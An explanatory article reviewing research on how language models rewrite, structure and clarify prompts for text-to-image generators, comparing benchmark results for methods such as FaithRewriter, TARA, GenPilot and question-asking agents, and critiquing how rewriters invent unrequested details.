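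By this measure, the full record beat the basic fields by 26 points, or 39 more wins than losses. With longer prose, by contrast, five existing open generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.1-dev, all produced worse images from their longest captions than from their shortest. The test shows what one AI model preferred, since no people took part.

For the complete system, the researchers retrained Qwen-Image on structured prompts and trained a large language model as the prompter, partly with feedback from the images. They also made a control version with the same images and the same amount of training but with prose throughout. The table gives its results on GenEval2 and on T2I-CoReBench, a test of composition and reasoning, along with scores for two narrower skills:

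| System | GenEval2 | T2I-CoReBench | Placing objects | Rendering text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, no rewriting | 33.8 | 58.9 | 0.76 | 85.5 |
| Qwen-Image, its official rewriter | 52.8 | 74.7 | 0.87 | 65.0 |
| Qwen-Image, retrained on prose | 56.2 | 76.1 | 0.86 | 68.0 |
| Qwen-Image, retrained on fields | 72.5 | 85.2 | 0.93 | 72.1 |
| Nano Banana | 44.6 | 75.9 | – | 86.3 |
| GPT-Image-1 | – | 72.6 | 0.75 | 86.4 |

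In the most informative comparison, between the two retrained versions, the one trained on fields did better in every column. Extra training alone therefore does not explain its lead, although the captions again differed in content as well as format. Its advantage on GenEval2 looks especially large because that score is a geometric mean, which drops sharply when an image misses even one requirement. With an ordinary mean, it scored 90.6 and the other version scored 84.5.

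Text in the images was worse with every kind of rewriting, and the structured version recovered only part of the loss. Other open systems scored well below the structured version overall. LongCat-Image, for example, scored 59.6 on T2I-CoReBench. Both closed systems in the comparison were from 2025, so the results don't show how structured prompts compare with newer closed systems such as GPT-Image-2.

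### A language model fills the blanks

During training, every record describes a real image, so each field has a correct value. When someone types "a bicycle against a wall with a bag on it", there is no image yet, but the prompter still has to give the bag a colour, a bounding box and a depth. The language model now supplies the brown leather that the generator used to add, as happens in commercial revision layers.

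The prompter learned to fill these fields from pairs of captions and records. Chen and colleagues describe each record as one plausible completion of its caption, so the prompter learns which completions are common and probably has defaults of its own. In their tests, it always chose the most likely next token, so the same request produces the same record every time. All the images then have the same colour of bag in the same place, and comparing them would not reveal that the bag was a guess.

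The benchmarks hardly penalise such inventions, because the judge that scored how well images matched their prompts had instructions to accept extra elements that didn't contradict the request.

Fields make the invented details easier to find. A user who can see the record can read that the bag is brown and change that one word. Chen and colleagues show examples in which editing a field changes an object's material or position and leaves most of the picture alone, but these are selected examples without a measured success rate. The user also still has to notice the detail in a record that averages almost 1,400 tokens.

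### Auditing reasons for imagined details

Chen and colleagues tried to stop the prompter from inventing details arbitrarily. In one stage of training, the prompter learned to write out its reasoning before filling in the fields of the record. The examples came from a teacher model that could see both the caption and the finished image, and that explained how someone with only the caption could arrive at the record.

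A teacher model that can see the original photograph may simply describe it. If it writes that the man's shirt is coral pink because the shirt in the photograph is coral pink, the prompter learns to assert specific details without a basis. The researchers therefore had Gemini 3 Pro run five separate checks on each example: whether it contained imagined details without a stated reason, whether the image matched the caption, how the reasoning introduced new details, whether it gave reasons only after making decisions, and whether each step was in the right part of the text.

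Only 34.2% of the 172,208 examples passed. Unsupported details were the most common problem, present in 71.9% of the rejected examples and the only problem in 40.7%. Nearly half of all the examples the teacher wrote therefore had serious trouble with unsupported details, even though its instructions required it to give the reason before each decision.

The auditor's instructions use a bag of sweets to illustrate the problem. The sentence "The bag is opened, with a tear on the right side" is unacceptable because it gives no reason for the bag to be open or for the tear to be on the right. The approved version describes an opened bag with a small tear because the prompt's casual snacking mood suggests that someone has already started eating.

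This reason explains the tear, but not which side it is on. The approved version just leaves out "on the right". An image of the bag still has to show the tear somewhere, so its position is decided at a later step. The audit would not catch an unjustified position there, because the instructions exempt bounding boxes from needing a reason. For the bicycle, the prompter would have to justify describing the bag as brown, but it could put the bag's box over the handlebars without explanation.

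A stated reason makes a choice easier to inspect. Someone who reads that the bag is open because the mood is casual can disagree and ask for a sealed one. Having to state a reason also discourages details unrelated to the request.

The reason given for a detail does not show that the user wanted it. The instructions allow purely creative reasons, such as choosing a coral pink shirt to add warmth to a family meal. They also allow common knowledge about what is typical, which often just restates the default. An example would be "Bicycle bags are typically brown leather."

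The stated reason also may not be the real cause of the choice. The teacher had already seen the shirt when it explained why pink would be a good colour. The check for back-filled reasons can catch text that gives a decision before its reason, but it could miss a back-filled reason that comes first. The audit also covered only the training examples, so its figures don't measure how often the finished prompter adds unexplained details.

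### FIBO and complete captions

Bria AI trained a generator this way before ByteDance did. *Generating an Image From 1,000 Words* (Gutflaish, Kachlon and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's open generator, FIBO, which learned entirely from long JSON captions. The training set had 120 million licensed images, with captions that averaged about 1,160 tokens.

FIBO's developers, like DALL-E 3's, blame training captions that leave out details. They say a generator trained on incomplete captions learns to ignore parts of its prompt. FIBO's captions follow a fixed list of fields, so the important details are nearly always present. The fields resemble ByteDance's, but they give positions in words such as "top-left" instead of coordinates.

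To test the idea, Gutflaish and colleagues trained two small generators on the same images, one with long structured captions and the other with short ones. They compared the generators using FID, which measures the statistical difference between generated and real images. The generator trained on long captions scored 19.0 and the other scored 34.0 (lower is better). The difference is large, but the test doesn't show how much of it came from the fields and how much from the length. FID also doesn't measure whether an image follows its prompt.

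A second test addressed that question more directly. The researchers described 60 real photographs in text, had generators recreate them from the descriptions, and asked people which copy looked more like the original. FIBO won 59% of its comparisons with Qwen-Image and lost 22%, with the rest tied. When people instead chose the image they preferred, the two models were about equal, at 42% and 40%. The training seems to have improved control over the picture more than its general appeal.

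FIBO also needs a language model to expand short requests, so it has the same problem with blank fields. Its captions also use left and right in two ways. The model that wrote them had instructions to describe body parts from the person's own perspective, so a "left arm" may appear on the right of the image, while "top-left" in the same record refers to the image. The judges in ByteDance's tests read left and right from the viewer's position. A user who writes "left hand" therefore needs to know which convention the generator learned.

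### Using fields with an ordinary generator

Most of these gains depended on training the generator, which users can't do. One ByteDance experiment comes closer to their situation. The researchers kept the trained generator fixed and asked four general-purpose language models to rewrite the same requests, once as prose and once as fields. GPT-5.4 then compared the images with those from a weaker baseline and rated how well each image matched its prompt, from 0 to 10.

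| Language model | Net preference, prose | Net preference, fields | Match, prose | Match, fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 8.75 | 8.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.7 | 34.7 | 8.62 | 8.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | 30.0 | 32.0 | 8.49 | 8.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.3 | 21.3 | 8.11 | 8.69 |

Fields improved net preference by only 1.3 to 2 points, or two to three prompts out of 150. Images also matched their prompts slightly better, but ratings for physical structure fell a little with all four language models. For net preference, the choice of model mattered much more than the format, and prose from GPT-5.5 did better than fields from any of the other three.

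This generator was trained on both prose and structured prompts. An ordinary generator trained on little JSON is less likely to benefit from it and may not be able to use a bounding box. The small improvement from adding tuples to Stable Diffusion XL is consistent with this, although that generator dates from 2023. For most current users, the five plain clauses about the bicycle probably work about as well as a JSON record with the same content.

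That could change as more developers train on structured captions, as Ideogram 4's developer already has. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) reports that captions with predefined fields captured more details than dense prose, and *Wan-Image* (2026) describes a generator trained on a mix of raw captions, ordinary descriptions and JSON. Users of such generators have more reason to try the developer's own format, because field names and position conventions differ between systems.

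## Rewriters corrected by the images they produce

A language model that rewrites prompts, whether as prose or by filling in fields, usually works from text alone. It can produce a description that reads well with no information about how the image will turn out. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "a glass of water turned upside down", which a rewriter may expand into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air.

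When a rewritten prompt describes an impossible scene, the mistake is visible in the generated image. The image is much less useful for catching details that are possible but unwanted. For example, if a rewriter adds brown leather to the bicycle prompt, the result is a good picture of a brown leather bag, with no visible mistake.

### Rewards based on the finished image

In *PromptEnhancer*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025) at Tencent trained a rewriter for the generator HunyuanImage 2.1 without changing the generator itself. To create training examples, one model wrote short captions for millions of pictures, imitating what users type, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the captions into detailed prompts. Annotators then chose the best of the competing prompts by looking at the images made from them. The rewriter, a seven-billion-parameter language model, learned to imitate 485,119 of these examples.

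In the second stage, the rewriter wrote eight versions of each prompt, and the generator made an image from each. A scoring model trained on 24 kinds of requirement, such as counts, materials and negation, rated how well each image matched the user's original prompt. Reinforcement learning then made the rewriter more likely to produce versions like those that scored best.

The score compares the image with the original prompt, so if the rewriter adds a brown bag and the generator draws it correctly, the score stays the same unless the bag interferes with something the user asked for.

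Accuracy rose by an average of 5.1 percentage points over the 24 kinds of requirement, with larger gains in some, including counting (15.0) and resemblance (17.3), as in "a lake shaped like a guitar". Accuracy on size did not change, and text placement got slightly worse (−0.7). The test covered the same 24 kinds of requirement as the reward, so it shows that the training improved what it targeted but provides little evidence about other details.

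The rewriter also learned at least one default from its examples. Gemini's instructions were to keep the colours, sizes and positions in the user's prompt, but to assume a photographic style if the prompt didn't mention one.

### Drawing a rewrite to find its mistakes

*PromptEnhancer* reduces each image to a single reward, which doesn't identify the words that caused a problem. FaithRewriter, the method that Liu, Ji and colleagues developed, has a vision-language model look for those words and replace them. It prepares each training example in five steps:

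1. **Rewrite:** a language model expands the user's prompt without seeing an image.
2. **Render:** a generator draws the expanded prompt.
3. **Diagnose:** a vision-language model compares the image with the user's prompt and looks for errors in position, attributes, physics, counting, negation and implied meaning. If it finds no clear error, the procedure discards the example.
4. **Revise:** the same model identifies the wording responsible and corrects it, with instructions to keep everything the user asked for.
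5. **Verify:** the generator draws the revised prompt, and a judge checks that the error has gone, that the image still fits the user's prompt and that nothing new has gone wrong.

Between 35% and 45% of the candidates pass every step, so 10,000 training examples take 22,000 to 28,000 prompts.

In one example, the user's prompt describes a man at a grill leaning back slightly from a flare-up. The expanded version has him lean back "exaggeratedly" from "large, orange flames", without specifying where the flames come from. In the resulting image, a fireball bursts from his spatula. In the revised prompt, the spatula is on the grate, the flames rise from the grill beneath it, and the man leans back only slightly. The new image passes the check.

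The revised prompt still has large, orange flames, although the user's sentence about them mentions neither quality. The revision step's instructions are to keep the expanded wording wherever it was correct, and an addition counts as correct if it doesn't contradict the user. The method therefore removes the fireball but tends to keep harmless inventions.

### Training a small rewriter on the corrections

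Drawing and checking two images for every prompt would be slow in everyday use, so FaithRewriter does this only to prepare training data. A small language model first learns to imitate the revised prompts. It then goes through preference training, which shows it two rewrites of the same prompt and teaches it to favour one of them. The standard formula is:

loss = −log σ(β · [log(π(w) ÷ π₀(w)) − log(π(l) ÷ π₀(l))])

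Here w is the revised prompt and l is the expanded prompt that led to an error. π is the probability the model assigns to a prompt, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this stage, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes in π.

At the start, both ratios are 1, so the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of w and halves that of l, the bracket becomes log 4 and the loss falls to about 0.626.

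The researchers paired each revised prompt with another expanded version rather than with the user's original. The revised prompt is almost always longer than the original, so that pairing might have taught the model just to write more. Two expanded versions are about equally long and detailed, so the correction accounts for more of the difference between them. The finished rewriter works from text alone and doesn't need to generate images.

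### How much the corrections help

Liu, Ji and colleagues tested three small language models on prompts of their own, using Qwen-Image to draw the pictures. Each prompt came with ten multiple-choice questions about the image. The table gives the percentage that Gemini answered correctly:

| Language model | Rewriting without training | Trained on text-only rewrites | FaithRewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
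| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.0 | 59.1 | 63.3 |
| Hunyuan 7B | 64.2 | 66.4 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.7 | 68.8 | 74.8 |

The users' original prompts scored 62.1, higher than three of the nine results in the table. This contradicts the paper's claim that every kind of rewriting beat the original prompts. According to all three judges in the study, rewriting with the untrained Llama model gave worse results than leaving the prompts unchanged.

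With Llama, FaithRewriter scored only 1.2 points higher than the unchanged prompt, although the gain was five to six points with the other two judges. With Qwen3-8B, it scored 12.7 points higher. The choice of language model therefore mattered about as much as the training method. *PromptEnhancer*, which is built on the same Hunyuan model as the middle row, scored 68.6.

A further experiment with the Hunyuan model supports the idea that images reveal errors that text does not. When a language model criticised and revised its own rewrites without images, the score rose only from 66.4 to 66.5. Revising them after looking at an image raised it to 68.1, adding the verification step raised it to 69.6, and preference training raised it to 70.8.

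The gain was much smaller on GenEval, an older test with short prompts such as "a photo of a train above a potted plant":

| GenEval category | Original prompt | FaithRewriter (Qwen3-8B) |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Attributes | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Counting | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Colours | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Overall | 0.87 | 0.89 |

The researchers' own test favours their method, because its questions cover the same kinds of error that the training data targeted. But longer prompts also give a rewriter more to correct. On SpatialGenEval, another group's test with complicated scenes, the overall score rose from 63.1 to 70.8. The score for partly hidden objects rose most, from 38.2 to 53.4, while position rose from 69.2 to 74.8 and attributes from 80.5 to 82.6. SpatialGenEval's questions closely resemble those in the researchers' own test, so these results are only partly independent support.

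About 60 volunteers from the researchers' institution also preferred FaithRewriter's images, giving them an average rank of 1.4 out of 4 for faithfulness. Images from the original prompts came last at 3.6. The volunteers ranked the untrained Llama model's images above those from the original prompts, while the automatic judges found the reverse. The volunteers may have been responding to richer pictures, although they had been told not to rank by looks alone.

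### A different repair for each kind of error

FaithRewriter's corrections take whatever form the vision-language model chooses. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *One Rewrite to Fix Them All?*, argue that different errors need different wording. Their method, TARA, needs no training and works on one picture at a time. It breaks the prompt into yes-or-no requirements, has a vision-language model check them against the image, and assigns each failed requirement one of eight repairs. These are five of them:

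| Error | Repair |
|---|---|
| Missing object | Name the object directly and put it in the foreground |
| Wrong count | Give the number as a word and a digit, and ask for separate, fully visible objects |
| Wrong attribute | Put the adjective directly before its noun and repeat the pairing once |
| Wrong relation | Describe a simple layout that gives both objects a place |
| Missing or illegible text | Quote the exact words and ask for large, clear letters |

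A language model writes several drafts of the prompt, including one that uses these repairs and one that makes the smallest possible additions, and merges them into one. The generator then draws one new image. TARA keeps the new image only if it satisfies more of the requirements than the first image, and otherwise returns the first image.

A worked example in the paper's appendix starts with a prompt for a "few" white flowers with a "few" leaves in the background. The first image scored 0.67. The merged prompt asked for "exactly two white flowers and exactly five leaves", and its image scored 1.00. Liu, Ma and colleagues describe this as fixing two vague counts.

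But the user didn't ask for two flowers or five leaves, so both numbers are hallucinated details. Exact numbers may be easier to draw and check than "few", which would explain the higher score. The numbers could still be wrong for someone who imagined four flowers. The improvement could also be luck, since each draft also got only one image. None of the drafts' images scored above 0.67.

A second example has the same problem. The prompt lists a person on a chair, a monitor and a vase on a table. TARA's version raises the score from 0.55 to 0.91 by clarifying where the chair is, but it also puts "a vase and a pot" on the table, although the prompt as printed in the paper doesn't mention a pot.

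The researchers compared TARA with VisualPrompter, an earlier method that also checks the image but applies the same general expansion to every error. They used four open generators and two sets of prompts, DSG and TIFA, each with its own questions:

| Prompts | Original prompt | VisualPrompter | TARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | 68.3 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| TIFA | 76.2 | 82.8 | 85.4 |

TARA beats uniform rewriting by 5.6 points on DSG (95% interval 4.7 to 6.5) and 2.6 on TIFA (1.6 to 3.6). However, the model that gave these scores also chose which of TARA's two images to keep, so any mistakes it made in favour of the second image would raise TARA's score. When four other models rescored the same images, the advantage on DSG shrank to between 2.7 and 4.1 points.

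Part of the gain may also come from having a second try. The researchers did not test the simplest alternative, which is to generate two images from the original prompt and keep the better one. Removing TARA's specialised repairs lowered the score by 3.8 points, but it is unclear which prompts this result applies to. The full method scores 82.8 in that comparison and 76.4 in the main results, although both are supposed to cover the same number of images.

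Most repairs didn't work. The new image was better in 27.7% of cases with a wrong relation, 27.0% with a wrong count and 24.5% with a wrong attribute. The categories overlap because one prompt can have several errors. Missing or illegible text was the hardest to repair, at 22.5%.

The study also included rewriters designed to make images more attractive, but on average they made the images less faithful. Promptist, the early rewriter that adds style words, scored 64.6 on DSG, almost four points below the original prompts.

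### Repairing colour, size and number over several rounds

*GenPilot* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) revises the prompt for up to ten rounds. In each round, a vision-language model answers questions about the image and separately writes a caption to compare with the prompt. GenPilot matches each error to the part of the prompt it concerns, writes up to 20 alternative prompts, scores the images they produce, and continues from the most promising group of similar prompts. It keeps a record of what failed in earlier rounds.

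The researchers had GPT-4o summarise the repairs that emerged. Where the original prompt had not defined a pear's colour precisely, the new prompt specified "Pantone 376C", a shade from a commercial colour system. Another new prompt, for an oversized ball beside a basketball hoop, emphasised that the ball was too big to go through.

The repair to the ball follows from what the user wanted and replaces a vague size with a relation that anyone can check in the picture. The original prompt didn't specify the pear's exact shade, so that detail doesn't follow from what the user wanted. The paper doesn't report how closely generators reproduce a Pantone colour, or how often either kind of repair succeeds.

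GenPilot took four rounds to correct an image for a prompt requesting six baozi (steamed buns). The first image had only three. GenPilot tried "exactly six", then "six six six", then "exactly six" again in a slightly different sentence, and the second and third attempts produced five buns each. In the fourth round it wrote "precisely six", and the image was correct. Since "exactly" and "precisely" mean the same thing here, the success may have been due to chance rather than the new word.

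GenEval results suggest that repeated rewriting helps more with position and colour than with counting. With FLUX.1 schnell, the score for position rose from 29.0% to 41.5%, and the score for matching colours to the right objects rose from 44.5% to 52.3%. The counting score barely changed, from 59.1% to 60.6%. FaithRewriter had a larger gain in counting, but it used a different generator.

Ye and colleagues also measured how much it helps to generate more images without changing the prompt, which the TARA study did not. On 264 difficult prompts, FLUX.1 schnell scored 68.2 with the original wording, 70.3 with extra computation spent on more images from the same prompt, and 73.3 with GenPilot. Better wording therefore seems to account for more than half of GenPilot's gain, and extra attempts alone could achieve the rest.

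When an image contains objects it shouldn't, GenPilot usually revises the prompt to say they are absent, for example by stating that an empty room has no benches. This can backfire with open generators, which often draw the things a prompt excludes.

### Details that the checks never ask about

All these methods check an image against what the user wrote. Like question-based scoring, they therefore cannot determine whether the user would welcome or object to an unrequested detail, such as a brown bag.

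A rewriter can add new details even when it corrects a real mistake. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, measured this with a vision-language model that rewrites a prompt after seeing a failed image. The model's revisions were more than twice as long as the original prompts, and 59% to 74% of them added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't requested. When an image for "four brown monkeys" showed only three, the revision restored the number but also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light.

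The researchers used such revisions to train generators, which then began adding the same kinds of details without being prompted. To measure this effect, they told the critic to include a sunset in every revision. Before training, 2.2% of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's test images showed a sunset. After five rounds, more than 80% did, even though the users' prompts had not changed. Telling the critic to limit its additions did not prevent the effect.

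Their solution is to separate the correction from the rest of the revision. The critic writes a sentence with a blank in it, and the method fills the blank once with the intended detail and once with the error. The two versions might be "four brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset" and "three brown monkeys on a mossy log at sunset". The generator then learns to aim for:

target = v(user's prompt) + k · [v(corrected version) − v(mistaken version)]

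Here v is the generator's prediction of how the half-finished image should change, and k sets the strength of the correction. The log and the sunset appear in both versions, so subtracting one prediction from the other mostly cancels them and leaves the difference between three and four.

With this method, the share of images containing sunsets stayed below 4%, while the GenEval2 score still rose by 11.1 points on the same generator. This is good evidence that a correction doesn't have to add unwanted scenery.

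The experiment involved training image generators, not prompt rewriters, but FaithRewriter could have the same problem. Its small language model is trained on whole revised prompts, including any invented details that remain in them, such as the large orange flames. Liu, Ji and colleagues did not measure how often the model adds details that nobody requested.

A checker can also check facts that the prompt leaves out. *Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) describes an older benchmark, I-HallA, which uses 200 prompts from science and history textbooks. GPT-4o compared generated images with accurate ones, mostly the textbooks' own figures, and used the differences to write 1,000 questions, which people reviewed. One asks how many hydrogen atoms a molecule has, which the prompt doesn't say.

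Questions like these could show a rewriter that it had left out an important fact. But they work only when the correct answer can be looked up, and textbooks don't contain details like the colour of a particular user's bag.

### Leaving a good prompt alone

One way to limit unwanted additions is to rewrite only when necessary. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a report on an open family of generators, recommends that a rewriter leave clear, complete and consistent prompts essentially unchanged. According to the report, rewriting under this rule "can only help and never hurt".

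The rule of leaving good prompts alone is sensible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The rule protects only the prompts that the rewriter identifies as good. The rewriter can still misclassify a clear prompt or fill in an incomplete one incorrectly.

The report's example shows how much the rule lets a rewriter invent. The rewriter turns "Newton's Laws of Motion Poster" into a description of a dark navy chalkboard with three sections, a shopping cart, a rocket and a line of text at the bottom. The rewriter chose nearly all of this, though many users would be pleased with the poster.

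The published scores also count against the claim. The report tests its Turbo generator with and without a rewriter that reasons about the prompt first:

| Test | Without rewriting | With rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, position | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| GenEval, attributes | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| GenEval, overall | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| DPG-Bench (long prompts) | 88.4 | 87.2 |
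| Qwen-Image-Bench, English prompts | 51.6 | 53.6 |

Rewriting helped with attributes and counting, and improved the score on Qwen-Image-Bench, a newer test that also rates quality and creativity. But the position score on GenEval fell by 16 points. The position prompts state plainly where the objects should go, so the rule is supposed to protect them. The report doesn't include the rewritten prompts, so it isn't clear whether the rewriter broke the rule or made small changes that had a large effect.

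The report gives GenEval little weight because its rankings no longer match people's preferences. GPT-Image-2, for example, is the favourite in human comparisons but scores in the middle of the group on GenEval. This mismatch is a good reason not to choose a generator by its overall GenEval score, but it doesn't justify dismissing the drop in the position score, which measures whether objects are where the user asked for them.

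GenPilot also made results worse on some easy prompts. With FLUX.1 schnell, success fell from 99.7% to 97.2% on prompts for a single object and from 86.6% to 84.6% on prompts for two objects. FaithRewriter may have a similar weakness, because its training discards every example in which the first image was already right. The small language model is therefore never trained on cases where it is best to leave the user's prompt unchanged.

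TARA returns the original image unless the new one scores higher. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on the rewriter's judgement beforehand, because it tests the result. It requires a second image for about two thirds of prompts. The score covers only the requirements on the checklist, so a new image that puts the chair in the right place but adds an unwanted pot still counts as an improvement.

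## Asking the user about missing details

A rewriter can add a colour to the bicycle prompt, but it can't know which colour the user had in mind without asking. If it asks, the user also knows about the detail and has agreed to it, which they haven't when a revision layer or a language model filling in blank fields chooses for them. But questions take time, and a single picture has far more unstated attributes than anyone would want to be asked about, so much of the research is about which questions to ask.

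### Clarifying ambiguous sentences

In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) tested clarifying questions on early generators. They built a benchmark of 1,200 ambiguous prompts with 4,690 possible interpretations. In 510 prompts, the ambiguity comes from grammar or from a reference to something earlier in the text. For example, "An elephant and a bird flying" doesn't make clear whether the elephant is flying too. Another 355 prompts name an activity or occupation but not the person's gender, age or skin colour. The rest are mostly longer versions or combinations of these.

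"The girl looks at the bird and the butterfly; it is green" has the same problem as "a bag on it" in the bicycle prompt. Mehrabi and colleagues tried two ways of resolving such prompts:

- **Asking a question:** a language model asks "Is the bird green?" and the user answers.
- **Offering interpretations:** the model lists "The bird is green" and "The butterfly is green", and the user picks one.

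Either way, the system adds the answer to the end of the prompt as a separate sentence. To measure the effect, a person played a user with one interpretation in mind. OpenAI's DALL-E and an open model, DALL-E Mega, generated images from the original and clarified prompts, and a question-answering model checked whether each image showed the intended interpretation.

*Resolving Ambiguities in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), the version published a year later, reports that clarification increased the share of faithful images by more than 11% on average. People who judged a sample of 400 images also found an overall improvement. Adding the answer to the prompt as a plain extra clause worked about as well as combining the two into a more natural sentence.

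The gain applies only to prompts for which the language model asked a useful question, because the person did not answer the other questions. Clarification also worsened the results for some sentences with prepositions, such as "The girl approaches the shelf with a green plate". Mehrabi and colleagues attribute this to the generators' general difficulty with prepositions.

### Graphs of what the user might want

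Most missing details have nothing to do with ambiguous wording. Even when it is clear that the bag is on the bicycle, the bag's colour is still unknown. In *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024), Hahn, Zeng and colleagues at Google DeepMind address missing details by building agents that question the user and update the prompt with the answers.

A language model first turns the prompt into a belief graph, which records what the user probably wants. The graph contains:

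- **Entities:** things the prompt mentions, things it doesn't mention but that are likely to appear, and background properties such as the time of day. Each has a probability of being in the picture.
- **Attributes:** properties of an entity, such as colour, with a probability for each possible value.
- **Relations:** how two entities are connected, such as a fork lying on a table, also with probabilities.

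Every item also has an importance score from 0 to 1. For a prompt about a homemade breakfast, the graph might give a 9% probability that the food is American and a 35% probability that the picture includes a fork. The user can edit these entries directly or answer the agent's questions. After each answer, a language model merges the new information into the prompt, with instructions not to add anything else, and builds a new graph.

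The probabilities are the language model's estimates of what the user wants. They don't measure how often the image generator draws each value.

### Choosing a question

One of the agents chooses questions with a formula. For an attribute, the score is:

score = I(entity) × I(attribute) × P(entity) × H

Here I is importance, P is the probability that the entity appears, and H is the uncertainty about the attribute's value, measured as entropy in bits.

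Suppose the graph for the bicycle prompt lists four equally likely bag colours, and gives a 90% probability that the bag is on the side facing the viewer and 10% that it is on the far side. The uncertainties are:

- **Colour:** log₂ 4 = 2 bits
- **Side:** −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

An answer about colour would remove more than four times as much uncertainty, so the agent should ask about colour if both details matter equally.

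But suppose the picture is for a black-and-white leaflet showing which side of the rack the bag clips onto. Colour might have an importance of 0.1 and side 0.9. If the bag is certain to appear and has an importance of 1, colour scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.20 and side scores 0.9 × 0.47 ≈ 0.42. The agent should now ask about the side, even though it is fairly confident of the answer.

The formula is only as good as the language model's estimates. If the model assigns a 97% probability to the bag being brown and 3% to black, the uncertainty about colour falls to about 0.19 bits, and the agent will probably ask about something else. A strong default can therefore prevent the question that would have corrected it. The importance scores have a similar weakness, because the model has no information about the leaflet unless the user mentions it. Hahn and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that importance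 doesn't vary from person to person.

These weaknesses may explain why the formula did worst of the three strategies tested. It sometimes led the agent to ask about things the prompt had already settled, such as whether there was a cake. A second agent had a language model write the question from the graph, but relied too heavily on importance scores that were sometimes wrong. The best agent wrote its questions without the graph, using only the conversation and some general principles, such as not repeating a question. It also asked broader questions, such as "What else is present in the image?", which take more effort to answer but can add several details at once.

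### Tests with simulated users and human raters

To test the agents, Hahn and colleagues gave a language model a detailed description of a target picture and had it play the user, answering 15 questions from the agent. The agents started from a short prompt and sent the final prompt to Imagen 3, which is now an old generator. VQAScore measured how well each image matched the full description. The table shows the results for the best agent on three sets of pictures. The last column shows how often human raters, comparing four images, judged the one from the short prompt closest to the target in content.

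| Pictures | VQAScore, short prompt | VQAScore, after questions | Short prompt's image ranked closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Captions | 0.30 | 0.78 | 18.4% |
| ImageInWords | 0.37 | 0.66 | 21.5% |
| DesignBench | 0.35 | 0.96 | 12.7% |

The scores rose a lot, but on ImageInWords they rose by a factor of about 1.8, less than the factor of at least two that the paper claims. Some increase was almost guaranteed, because the simulated user supplied details from the same description used for scoring. The study also didn't compare the agents with a rewriter that expands the prompt without asking questions.

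The paper reports that human raters chose an agent's image in more than 80% of cases, but they would have done so 75% of the time by chance, because three of the four images came from agents. The difference was clearer for style, where raters ranked the short prompt's image first only 3% to 16% of the time.

Hahn and colleagues also surveyed 143 people who regularly use image generators. Of these, 55% were frequently frustrated by how many times they had to revise a prompt. About 60% thought clarifying questions were likely or very likely to help, and another 31.5% thought they could. These answers show interest in the idea, but they provide little evidence of how useful the questions are in practice, because respondents were judging proposed features.

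### Training a language model to ask

M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions. They value a question by how much its answer improves the expected result:

value = E[best expected result after the answer] − best expected result now

This measure can rank questions differently from the entropy formula. Without asking, the best guess about the bag's colour has a 25% chance of being right, so an answer adds 75 percentage points. The best guess about its side is already right 90% of the time, so an answer adds only 10. If colour has an importance of 0.2 and side has 1, side scores higher under the entropy formula (0.47 against 0.40), but colour scores higher under this measure (0.15 against 0.10).

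Calculating the value of every possible question would be impractical, so the model learned from practice conversations. The researchers took very detailed descriptions of photographs, written by people, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and turned the rest into an ordinary request. A simulated user who knew the full description answered the model's questions but was instructed not to volunteer anything else. The model's reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in its final prompt.

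On 78 new photographs, with one question allowed per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 27.7% of the details and the trained model 78.2%. When neither could ask questions, the untrained model recovered 14.8% and the trained model 13.6%. Training therefore improved the model's questions but not its guesses. Guessing was also a poor substitute for asking, since it recovered only about one hidden detail in seven.

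The trained model's questions were also 22 to 37 words longer on average, and they drew longer answers. In a version of the test where the models decided when to stop, the trained ones led by 45 to 58 points. That lead fell to 6 to 17 points after the researchers adjusted for the number of questions and the length of the questions, answers and final prompts. The adjustment may be too strict, because a good question naturally gets a fuller answer, but the smaller lead suggests that much of the gain came from longer exchanges.

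### What happened with real users

M R and colleagues then tested both models with 76 people. Each person saw a photograph, wrote a prompt to recreate it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked. They did this for six photographs, three with each model.

| Average per photograph | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the conversation | 195 | 267 |
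| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

People answered fewer questions and finished sooner with the trained model, although they read and wrote more. The model also used about half as many tokens, which makes it cheaper to run.

The last row shows the gain in cosine similarity to the photograph between the image from the person's first prompt and the image made after the questions. The trained model's gain was nearly twice as large, but both gains are small, and the study didn't test whether people could see the improvement. The first prompts were already long, with a median of 74 words, so there may have been less to ask about than in the ten-word bicycle prompt.

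### The costs of asking

In this study, people typically answered three questions per photograph, even though they were paid and could earn a bonus. An ordinary user may have less patience. The researchers trained a model with simulated users who could stop answering at any point, hoping it would learn to ask the most valuable questions first, but it did no better with impatient users than the model trained with patient ones. When the trained models were allowed to decide when to stop, they asked too few questions and recovered 7 to 13 points fewer details.

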